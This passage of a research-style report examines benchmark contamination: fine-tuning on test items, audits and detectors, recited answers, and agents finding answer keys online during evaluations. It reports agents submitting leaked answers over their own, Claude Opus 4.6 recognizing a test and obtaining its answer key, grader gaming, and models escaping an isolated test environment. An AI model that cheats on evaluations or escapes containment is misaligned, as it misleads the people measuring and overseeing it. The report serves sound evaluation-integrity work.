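Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH's official practice problems made models that had seen more than ten copies of the test set worse at predicting the test solutions. The models' predictions for renumbered problems mostly improved, so they were learning some mathematics while losing the memorized text. This does not necessarily contradict Kocyigit and Yildirim's result, because they used only five copies, and fine-tuning also helped at that level in the MATH experiment. The two teams also made different comparisons,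 and a contaminated model can get worse through fine-tuning but still do better than a clean one.

Training directly on test questions at this later stage has a much larger effect. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason step by step. A copy trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.47% on six benchmarks, mostly of mathematics. A second copy, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of all six benchmarks (13,735 examples in total), averaged 53.27%. A third, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.18%. The contaminated copy achieved more than half of the third copy's improvement over the first with about 1% as much data as the third.

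The 10.8-point gain was uneven across contests. The score rose from 21.67% to 40% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 problems in this benchmark, but stayed at 77.5% on the AMC 2023 contest.

Wang and colleagues had no step-by-step solutions to the test questions, so they trained on solutions written by another model, QwQ-32B. When QwQ-32B failed a question 64 times, they used one of its wrong solutions. It solved only 57% of the questions on Minerva Math, one of the six benchmarks. A developer with correct solutions might have got a larger gain.

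They also compared stages of training, this time leaking half of the questions. Leaking them in fine-tuning raised the Qwen model's average by 8.8 points. Leaking them only in reinforcement learning gave no gain over clean reinforcement learning for Qwen, and about 2 points for a Llama model. Reinforcement learning gives the model the question and feedback on whether its own answer was right, but no solution to read. The runs were also short, a single pass through a few thousand questions. Developers may train reasoning models for thousands of steps, and the result is weak evidence about runs that long.

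The earlier leak still inflated scores after reinforcement learning on clean data. The contaminated Qwen model averaged 45.6%, five points above a clean model given the same training, and the contamination had also become harder to detect.

### Private facts in place of solutions

In most of these experiments, the leaked items could have differed from the others in difficulty, or the model could have worked out some answers itself. *LeakScale* removes both problems by using made-up facts. Each of its 2,048 task families is a database query or a small Python function with one value missing. The model sees an arbitrary key and four candidate values. A private registry links the key to the correct value, which cannot be inferred from the task. A model that has not seen the registry can only guess, and is right 25% of the time.

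The experiment uses adapters, small sets of extra parameters that researchers train while leaving the rest of the model fixed. For each model and programming language there are two. Adapter A learns the registry entries for half of the families, and adapter B learns the entries for the other half. Each training record appears 32 times. Both adapters then take the whole test, and for each family the experimenter calculates:

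effect = accuracy with the adapter that saw the entry − accuracy with the adapter that did not

The average difference over all families is the effect of exposure. The subtraction cancels out the task's difficulty, because the task is the same on both sides, and any general benefit from training, because both adapters had the same amount of it.

The last three columns give the effect in percentage points:

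| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Original task | Reworded | Names changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

"Names changed" means that the task uses different names for its tables, columns or data fields. All twelve effects are positive, and none of their 95% confidence intervals includes zero.

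The effect sizes are harder to interpret. Even with the right adapter, the models were wrong about two thirds of the time or more. The experiment ran the adapters at reduced strength, with scaling factors between 0.28 and 0.44, and tested Gemma on SQL at the high temperature of 1.8. Other settings would probably have produced different effects. The experiment also used only one pair of adapters for each model and language, so it could not measure how much the effects vary between training runs. Full training on scattered web pages could also produce different effects.

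### Why rewording removed one gain and not the other

Rewording the problems eliminated the gain on MATH, even though the correct answers stayed the same. Rewording made almost no difference in *LeakScale*, so the models in the two experiments had learned different things.

The MATH models had memorized a long piece of text, which they recited only when the problem kept its original wording. The adapters in *LeakScale* had learned to connect a key with a value, and they could still use that connection because the reworded task contained exactly the same key. The effect therefore survived rewording partly because of the experiment's design, and disguising the key as well would make the test harder.

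Model size may have contributed, since Mistral 7B has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest MATH model, and Gemma 4 31B has about 90 times as many. Models that large can recognize a paraphrase, which the small ones perhaps could not.

Leaked test questions can teach a model more than their exact text or isolated facts. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned advanced reasoning models on half of a benchmark's questions, the models' confidence in their answers rose about equally on that half and the other half. The models seem to have learned how to approach that kind of question. Rewording the questions would not remove this knowledge, and some of it may be real ability.

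### Fine-tuning on labeled conversations

None of these experiments trained a model on conversations with human labels, so we can only infer how such training would affect an AttuneBench score. The effect would probably be closer to the one reported in *LeakScale* than to the one on MATH.

Only eleven people supplied the labels for the 200 conversations in *AttuneBench*, an average of about 18 conversations each. Someone who dislikes unrequested advice will probably mark it down in a conversation about debt and again in one about sleep. A model fine-tuned on some of that person's conversations might learn to link this private preference to their writing style or the details of their life, and so do better on conversations of theirs it had never seen. Rewording the conversations would not reliably remove the advantage. The comparison with a unique key isn't exact, because a writing style is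 a much vaguer cue and a good reader could infer some of these preferences from a single conversation.

A model could also learn habits that the participants share. If they usually prefer their own reply to the chatbot's two replies, a fine-tuned model would only have to spot the human reply to rank it correctly in most cases. Current models have plenty of room to improve this way, since the best of the eleven that *AttuneBench* tested ordered 64.6% of reply pairs correctly, and five tended to reverse the participants' ranking.

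This measure makes up about 16% of the headline score, so raising it from 65% to 90% would add about 4 points. The headline scores of all eleven models lie between 50.1 and 54.3, so one shortcut could move a model from last place to about first.

A direct test would fine-tune a model on conversations from some participants, then compare its scores on new conversations with the same people and with the others. The amount by which it scored higher with the familiar people would measure what it had learned about them as individuals. Improvement with the others would come from shared habits or from a real gain in skill, and separating the two would require conversations collected in a different format.

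## Audits of finished models for training on test data

Outside auditors who have only the finished model want to know whether it trained on the test items and how many points this added to its score. Most audits give evidence about only one of these. Testing the model on new questions can reveal that its score is inflated without showing the cause. If the model recites a test item, it has clearly seen that item, but it might have answered correctly without having seen it.

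### New questions of the same kind

The most direct audit gives a model new questions that match the old ones and compares the two scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, using a matching set called GSM1k. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems with the same number of solution steps and wrote a new one with that number, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if their answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the checks. The team dropped another 170 to keep the answers about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

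They then checked how closely the new problems matched GSM8K. People who were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 of the new ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every model size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. For a model that gets about 80% right, chance could produce a difference of roughly 3 points between sets of this size, so a consistent drop across a family is better evidence than a small drop in one model.

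Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to have larger gaps (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Memorization probably explains some of the gap, but most of the variation between models remains unexplained.

A model with no gap may still have trained on the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without one, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think a strong enough model can solve the new problems even if it trained on the test. This fits the formula for inflation, p × (m − a). When a model's true accuracy a is close to its accuracy m on items it has seen, the inflation is close to zero even if it has seen every item.

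### Harder questions and changed wording

A lower score on new questions could also mean that the new questions are harder. Researchers in image recognition ran into this problem with ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that they had used to compare models for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and period and hired crowd workers to check them under the original instructions.

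Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points, and the best model went from 83% to 72%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, however, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Because the slope is greater than 1, better models lost slightly less. If years of tuning against the same images had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they tested the models on only the easiest images they had collected, accuracies returned almost to their original levels.

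Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the accuracy drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 to the way the ImageNetV2 team matched images. The team used selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image fit its label. With only a few workers per image, some images that fit poorly score well by chance. The new candidates fit their labels less well on average, so more of the images that passed had scored well by chance. Correcting for this explained all but 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop.

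Comparing score drops across models helps to show whether harder questions or a leak caused them. Harder questions should lower every model's score, as on ImageNetV2, while a leak should mostly affect the models that trained on the leaked items. On GSM1k, the models with no gap serve as a control group. Like the comparison of GIM's two halves, this method would miss a leak that helped every model equally.

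MaxxBench, a successor from October 2026, uses modified versions of existing tasks instead of new ones. Its builders took 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, changed their requirements or starting code, and updated the tests to match. A change can be as small as requiring lowercase filenames. In the rerun reported in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

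These drops are larger than any on GSM1k but harder to interpret. Both models lost a similar amount, as they would if the tasks had become harder, and the rerun included no model known to be uncontaminated. With 89 tasks, the margin of error on each drop could be as large as 12 or 13 points, although using the same tasks in both versions should reduce it.

A model may also be brittle, meaning that small changes in wording lower its accuracy whether or not it has seen the original question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models on paraphrased benchmark questions. Their accuracy fell, but their ranking stayed mostly the same. A leak would be unlikely to help so many models equally, so brittleness probably explains much of the drop.

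Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, treat such drops as a sign of memorization. They had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions, and the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. But GPT-4o's own score rose from 58.8% to 67.7%, so the rewording may have changed how hard the questions were. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the original questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in the test setup. A model that does equally well on reworded questions may still have trained on the test data, since the gains in *LeakScale* persisted after rewording.

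### Overlap counts

A developer can search its own training data for the test questions. The usual method compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. With n = 13, a program takes tokens 1 to 13 of a question, then 2 to 14, and so on, and looks for each run in the training data. The question's overlap is the share of its tokens that belong to at least one matching run.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, audited two small language models this way. For each benchmark, they sorted the questions into four overlapping groups: those with less than 20% overlap, at least 20%, less than 80%, and at least 80%. They then compared each group's average score with the average for the whole benchmark:

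Z = (group average − overall average) ÷ standard error for a group of that size

They counted contamination as a significant help only if Z was above 2 or below −2 in all four groups. At n = 20, neither model met this condition on any benchmark. At n = 13, the larger model met it on one, the reading test DROP, where its overall average was 82.3:

| Overlap with training data | Questions | Average score | Z |
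|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 20% | 5,904 | 81.1 | −2.53 |
| At least 20% | 3,632 | 84.2 | 3.23 |
| Less than 80% | 6,576 | 80.8 | −3.25 |
| At least 80% | 2,960 | 85.5 | 4.85 |

If the questions with little overlap are as hard as the others, the leak added about 1.2 points to the overall score. This is a small effect given that 38% of the benchmark's questions had substantial overlap.

Even that effect may be due to chance. The Z values imply a standard error that treats the questions as independent, but DROP's questions are grouped. If accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, as in Miller's example, the largest Z would fall from 4.85 to about 1.6.

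The condition is also less strict than it looks, because its four tests amount to about two. The first two groups in the table together contain every question, so if one scores below average, the other must score above it. The same is true of the last two groups.

N-gram counts miss paraphrases, translations, and source material like the case reports in the genomics example from Angulo and colleagues. They also depend on the choice of n, as the DROP result shows. Comparing the groups would also fail if every question had leaked, because there would be no clean group.

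The models in this audit trained only on public datasets, so an outsider could in principle repeat the count, but nobody outside the company can do this for most commercial models. Reddy and Karmakar searched the web instead. They flagged an MMLU question if more than 30% of its 8-grams and the text of the correct answer appeared in the top five search results, and 13.8% of 513 questions met this test. The 66.7% rate for philosophy represents six of nine questions. They also estimate that contamination added about 4 points to MMLU accuracy, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by 0.4, so they assumed an effect rather than measuring it.

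### Statistical detectors

Other audits use the probabilities a model assigns to text, because a model usually assigns higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text it was not. The simplest detector measures the model's loss on an item, and a variant called Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens. LiRA compares the model's loss with that of a reference model, which helps distinguish text the model was trained on from text that is merely easy to predict.

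Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen item the model has seen as more familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models on half of each benchmark's questions and tested ten contamination detectors on them. Right after fine-tuning on the leaked questions, the average AUROC was 89.1% for LiRA and 75.5% for the loss detector. After a short run of reinforcement learning on clean problems, these fell to 80.1% and 61.3%. After a longer run of 156 steps, the loss detector performed close to chance.

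Most of the score inflation remained after reinforcement learning, so the models had retained the test questions. But reinforcement learning had made them more confident on unseen questions too, which narrowed the gap that the detectors rely on. The researchers traced the narrower gap to clipping, a common technique that limits how far one training step can move the model. Without clipping, the loss detector's AUROC fell by only 2 points instead of 14. Developers use clipping to keep training stable, so a company could hide a leak this way without intending to.

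Fine-tuning finished reasoning models on leaked questions left even less evidence. One 14-billion-parameter model's score on the six benchmarks rose from 59.8% to 69.2%. Across the four models tested, LiRA's average AUROC ranged from 52% to 66%. The detectors had to use the models' own responses because they had the questions but not the step-by-step solutions used in training. The models' confidence had also risen about equally on seen and unseen questions, which left little difference to detect.

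Detectors also do badly when a model has seen an item only once or twice. *Excess Separability* reports published results for seven detectors on models deliberately trained on one copy of PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, and two copies of CommonsenseQA. AUROC values ranged from 46.1% to 54.0%, where 50% is chance. A single exposure in a very large corpus leaves only a faint trace, and near-duplicates make seen and unseen text harder to tell apart. Bordt and colleagues estimated that one copy could still raise a score by up to 3 points.

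Some detectors have done better in published tests because of how researchers chose the items. If the items in the training data are older than the others, the two groups differ in topic and vocabulary, so a classifier can tell them apart without using the model.

Weak signals are more useful when an auditor combines many of them. LLM Dataset Inference does this by comparing a whole suspect dataset with a reference set the model was not trained on. CoDeC checks whether showing the model another item from the same dataset lowers its confidence. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) first tested both methods on 2,000-document samples from a corpus with known training and test portions. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases. CoDeC flagged all 32 as training data and was wrong in half, because it could not distinguish the portion used in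 training from a similar portion that was not.

In tests covering three methods and 25 models, Zarzecki and colleagues got the correct result in 201 of 335 cases (60%). Dataset inference gave false positives when the reference set differed in style or content from the suspect set. The third method generates its own reference set, but a typical benchmark was too small for it to do this well.

Size would be a problem for AttuneBench too. The dataset inference runs used 250 texts from each set to build a classifier and at least 1,000 more for the final test, while AttuneBench has 200 conversations. An auditor would also need a similar set of conversations that the model had never seen.

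One test needs no reference set and applies to benchmarks whose items could come in any order. A model that has not trained on the benchmark should not assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, so a model that does has probably trained on the benchmark file. *Excess Separability* describes this test as the most statistically careful of the methods that need no training corpus, but the test misses items that appeared in the training data one at a time or in a different order.

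### Recited answers and the retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Recitation of test items can be much more convincing evidence of contamination than a statistical signal. After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in their published order, with their reference solutions and a typo from the original, "examble." This is hard to explain without exposure to the test set.

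All four models in that audit reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model can write the second after seeing the first. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* therefore does not count these matches as evidence of a leak.

The same audit looked for hidden grading rules in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks for AI agents. When asked to list its instructions for a task on writing four-part harmony, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task never mentions them. It could have guessed these, since choir voice ranges are fairly standard. But while solving tasks normally, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated possible hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with only one for its predecessor. Better guessing could explain part of that difference. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier audit by R40 Research,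 in which the model kept following a hidden rule after the auditors had edited the task to contradict it.

Recitation was part of OpenAI's evidence when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The benchmark has 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports from public Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and its solution has to pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the two reasons for dropping the benchmark.

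An audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not have, such as a function name that the bug report never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task had not asked for.

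These flaws lower scores and would exist even if no model had ever seen the benchmark. They affect about 82 of the 500 tasks. A model that failed all of those and solved the rest would score about 84%, not far above the record of 80.9% that OpenAI cites. The slow progress among top models could therefore be largely due to flawed tests.

Contamination raises scores, and the flawed tests allow it to raise them further. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. This information gave it an advantage over a model without it, but does not show that it had trained on the benchmark itself, because the information is in Django's public release notes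 and an experienced Django programmer might know it too.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they had not been given. It reports that all three reproduced fixes or task descriptions for some tasks, and it illustrates this with one example from each:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** gave details of a task's description and its fix, including the exact new pattern for checking usernames, when the prompt contained only the task's ID. This is strong evidence of exposure.
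- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and the lines below it that a fix had deleted. Those lines were in the project's public code before the fix, so the model could have learned them without seeing the benchmark.
- **GPT-5.2** wrote the correct new condition for a fix after a hint that described most of it. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the condition before a step that it should follow.

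The statement supports OpenAI's conclusion that the three models had seen some of the material, but it does not give how many tasks each model could reproduce or how much this inflated each model's SWE-bench Verified score.

OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead until better benchmarks are available. When it questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, it also found some contamination, but less often, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. Other researchers have kept using SWE-bench Verified. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (August 2026) still lists Verified results for models from July, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol.

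### When the accurate answer is "unknown"

A clean audit supports only a narrow conclusion. If a model does as well on a well-matched set of new questions as on the old set, its old score is probably not inflated by more than the margin of error, whatever the model trained on. Finding no n-gram matches means that the searched data contained no long verbatim copies. A negative result from a detector means little unless the auditor knows how many times a model must see the test data before the detector works. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns that finding no matches in a recitation test does not prove the training data was clean.

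None of these results shows that a developer followed the rule against training on test data. To show that, someone would have to search the training data, including the data used after pretraining, for exact and reworded copies of test items. For closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, outsiders usually lack the training data and often the token probabilities that detectors use. Angulo and colleagues conclude that the truthful entry for overlap in such models is "often unknown." Writing "none found" would suggest that someone had been able to check the training data.

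New questions remain the best option for auditing a closed model because they require only the model's answers. They take a lot of work to write and are hard to match to the original questions later, so *Excess Separability* recommends that builders set aside a random share of the items before releasing a benchmark. The hidden and public items then differ only by chance, which avoids the matching problems of ImageNetV2. The hidden items must not leak, however. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to the developers of commercial models, and they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked.

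## Records of test runs in which models reached the answers

Auditors of a finished model have to infer what it saw in training, but when a model finds a benchmark's answers during a test, the harness can log every search, page and file involved for a reviewer to read. Such leaks break the second rule. Clean training data does not prevent them, because a model can look up the answers to a benchmark released after its training ended.

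### Copies of the test on the web

Search-time contamination happens when a model with web access finds test questions or answers online during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, studied three search agents from Perplexity on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (questions with short factual answers), and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They counted a question as leaked if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page whose address contained the benchmark's name.

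The agents retrieved such pages for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the dataset, and submitted that one instead. The official Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA files on Hugging Face were restricted, but other users had uploaded open copies, some with the canary string removed.

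On Humanity's Last Exam, two of the agents did better on the leaked questions than on the rest, one by more than 10 points and the other by 20. On GPQA, they did no better on the leaked questions. The leaked questions and the rest may differ in difficulty, so Han and colleagues reran the leaked questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. The rerun also showed an effect on GPQA for one agent, which the first comparison had not shown.

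Since about 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam leaked this way, a 15-point drop on those questions would lower the overall score by about half a point. However, Hugging Face is only one site. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than when models could search the whole web. Some of the newer pages may have contained test answers, while others may have contained useful information. The date filter also relied on incomplete page records.

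*Agent2World* (2025), which describes a system that writes simulation programs, reports a smaller check that found no leaks. It compared everything the system's web-searching agent had retrieved with the reference solutions for 50 tasks, and no task had a shared run of ten tokens. A sample of 50 could miss a leak that affects up to about 6% of tasks, and the check might miss a copied program with renamed variables.

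### Three levels of leakage on medical tests

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, read the logs in more detail. A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web repeatedly, opens pages and combines what it finds into an answer. The researchers ran one called Tongyi Deep Research on 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks, and sorted leaks into three levels:

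- **Benchmark metadata leakage.** The search results include the address of a likely copy of the benchmark or an exam-preparation site. Software checks each address against a list of sites and keywords. Some keywords are as general as "quiz" and "test," so a match is weak evidence.
- **Question-context leakage.** The agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or its source, but not the answer. Software finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the question's.
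- **Explicit answer leakage.** The agent opens a page with both the question and its answer. A second language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges this from the page's text. Its instructions tell it to reject similar questions with different details, such as another patient's age.

People then checked some of the model's judgments. On the MedQA benchmark, about 95% of the answer leaks it flagged were real. On 160 questions from another benchmark, Medbullets, every leak it flagged was real, but it missed about one leak in six.

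The agent found explicit answers to 507 of the 2,089 questions from MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams. The rate was about 8% for the medical part of MMLU and 3% or less for the other four benchmarks. The MedMCQA results break down as follows:

| What the agent found | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suspicious address | 533 | 90.24% |
| A suspicious address only | 934 | 84.37% |
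| The question without its answer | 115 | 61.74% |
| The answer | 324 | 97.53% |
| The answer, and elsewhere the question alone | 183 | 90.16% |

Over both groups in which the agent found the answer, its accuracy was about 95%.

The logs also record the agent changing its provisional answer after retrieving an explicit one. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was correct 19% of the time just before the retrieval and 79% of the time one turn later. The 19% is artificially low because Wang and colleagues counted a turn with no provisional answer as wrong. The 79% leaves out some later corrections, because websites sometimes listed the answer options in a different order, which misled the agent for a turn or two.

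### How much of the gain from web search was contamination

The agent scored 72.47% on MedMCQA with web search turned off and 87.34% with it on. Some of this gain came from finding the test answers, but an agent can also use the web to look up a drug's side effects, as a doctor might.

The agent correctly answered about 85% of the other 1,582 questions, for which the reviewers detected no leaked answer. If those questions were as hard as the whole set, searching raised the score on them by about 12 points.

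The agent scored about 10 points higher on the leaked questions than on the others, and 24% of the questions leaked. On the same assumption, the leaks added about 2.5 points to the overall score, a sixth of the gain from turning on search.

Wang and colleagues assume equal difficulty, but their own results are evidence against this. Reading a question's text on a website should not lower accuracy from 90% to 62%. The agent probably answered easy questions quickly and searched longer on hard ones, which gave it more chances to come across copies of the hard ones.

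The leaked questions were therefore probably harder than average too, so the leaked answers probably helped more. If the agent would have got only 62% of these questions right without the leaks, the leaks added about 8 points, more than half of the gain. The 62% comes from only 115 questions, which may have been unusually hard, so 8 points is probably too high. Someone could get a firmer estimate by rerunning the 507 leaked questions while blocking the pages that contained the answers, as Han and colleagues did.

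Wang and colleagues put the inflation across the benchmarks at up to 4%. This figure seems to come from a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.83% on the whole set and 20.78% on the questions for which no suspicious address appeared. However, it found explicit answers to only three questions. It got all three right, so those answers can account for at most 2 points. The groups of questions with and without suspicious addresses are also small enough that chance could explain the difference in their scores.

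Leaked answers, like training on test data, add little to the score of a model that can already answer the questions correctly. The researchers tested Gemini Deep Research on 100 MedQA questions, and it visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of them. But it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

Leakage also depends on which sources an agent searches, and limiting it to reputable sources does not prevent leaks if the benchmark was built from them. Valyu Deep Research, which uses curated sources such as the medical research database PubMed, had no detected leaks on the MedQA questions. But on 100 questions from PubMedQA, which is built from PubMed abstracts, the researchers report 65 leaks in one place and a rate of 78% in another.

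### Corrections to Claude Opus 4.6's scores

Some benchmarks test web search, so evaluators can't run them offline. BrowseComp, for example, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records two corrections to the model's BrowseComp scores, made after an improved review of the logs.

The review found three more cases in which the model, running as a single agent, had reached an answer by an unintended route. Anthropic marked those answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The review also found 11 cases in a setup where several agents share the work. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still solved 8 of them, and the multi-agent score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

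Each correction removed three correct answers, or 0.24 points, which is less than the standard error of a score on this benchmark, about 1 point. The rerun also shows that a model may find a leaked answer to a problem it could have solved anyway.

However, the two corrections used different methods, which affects the comparison between the setups. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the multi-agent setup would have scored 85.94%, and its lead over the single agent would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8.

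The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports two cases in which the model recognized that it was taking a test and obtained the answer key. Anthropic does not classify this as a security problem, because it had not restricted the model's searches.

Anthropic also corrected the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better review found three more cases. The original review had missed them even though another Claude model read every log and people checked the cases it flagged. The number of cases a review finds is therefore best read as a minimum.

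### Answers left in the test environment

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched logs of its past evaluations for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, summarizes the results and distinguishes "solution contamination," in which a model gets information that reveals the solution, from "grader gaming," in which it makes the scoring program accept a solution that does not do the intended task. Only solution contamination breaks the rule about labels.

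CAISI found successful solution contamination in 0.3% of its logs for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% of those for SWE-bench Verified. It describes these rates as lower bounds. They are also averages over several models. Both SWE-bench Verified cases came from OpenAI's o3, whose own rate was 0.4%. On Cybench, three cases came from GPT-5, one from o3, and none from the nine other models CAISI examined. Even rare contamination can distort a comparison when only some of the models use the leaked solutions.

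In those cases, the models found solutions on the internet. Answers can also be in the test environment from the start. CAISI discovered that it had accidentally left one Cybench solution in a configuration file, and that agents had found it.

Some SWE-bench tasks had a similar problem because their copies of the project's code still contained its later history, which could include the fix. In CAISI's logs, Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at later changes, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on. Angulo and colleagues cite another experiment in which restricting access to the later history lowered scores.

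CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains how CAISI searched the logs. Several language models read each log, along with a list of known kinds of cheating, examples of each, and the task's intended solution. Each model rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts a case if the average is at least 5. People checked every successful case in the published results.

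### What AttuneBench's questions could reveal

Labels can also leak through the choice of questions a harness shows the model. AttuneBench's participants answered yes/no questions about each reply, selected from a pool of 36. At each turn, a language model suggested the selection, and the participant could change it. A harness could show the evaluated model all 36 questions or only the ones the participant answered. *AttuneBench* describes a harness that includes the question text at each turn, which is compatible with either design. The code is public, so users can check which one it uses before they run a test.

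If the model sees only the selected questions, the selection itself gives it information. One question begins "If multiple emotions were present," and its inclusion suggests that the participant had mixed feelings, which could help the model predict the emotions the participant tagged. The benefit would be limited because the model predicts each turn's emotions before it answers that turn's yes/no questions, so a hint could only help on later turns. Much of the selection probably also reflects the text of the conversation, which the evaluated model can already read.

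The three replies the model ranks could reveal more, because the second and third reflect what the participant wanted. If only the first reply ends with a question, the participant probably did not want one. The model ranks the replies after it has predicted the preferences for that turn, so it can't use this clue for that turn's prediction. But if the harness keeps the replies in the model's context, they could help it predict the same person's preferences at the next turn.

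A follow-up question at the end of the conversation could leak a label more directly. Participants chose one of four options to rate how well the chatbot's replies had fit their needs, and only those who chose one of the two lowest were asked what had felt off. If the harness includes this follow-up in the model's input only when the participant answered it, its presence or absence shows which half of the scale the participant used. A random guess between the two remaining options would be right 50% of the time, compared with 25% for a guess among all four.

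That would add about half a point to the headline score. It could also help the model predict how the participant rated the chatbot's emotional skills, which makes up another 9% of the score. The leaderboard scores are so close that even a small leak could change the ranking if only some models used it.

The published results give some reason to doubt that the follow-up leaked the rating. The best model got 46.5% of the ratings right, which is below the expected score for guessing within the correct half of the scale, though the difference is within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got none of the follow-up answers right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got almost none. *AttuneBench* treats this as a failure to identify what had gone wrong. The harness may instead have let each model decide whether the follow-up applied, and these two may have left it blank because they had predicted a good rating.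 In that case, the harness was not revealing the low ratings.

Builders can avoid both leaks by asking the model every question each time and scoring only those that the participant answered. Evaluators could also test for a leak by giving a model the questions without the conversation. If there is no leak, the model should do no better with the real selection of questions than with one from another conversation.

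### Isolation, blocklists and log review

Running a test offline prevents the model from finding answers on the web. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. Its cybersecurity tests allow software installation and access to a short list of approved sites, because models had often used the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. Evaluators also have to remove old configuration files and later project history, since an offline model can still read them. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026 when models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment.

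For tests of web search, where isolation is unsuitable, Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of sources. This makes the comparison fairer, but the score measures how well an agent searches that collection, which may be easier or harder than searching the web.

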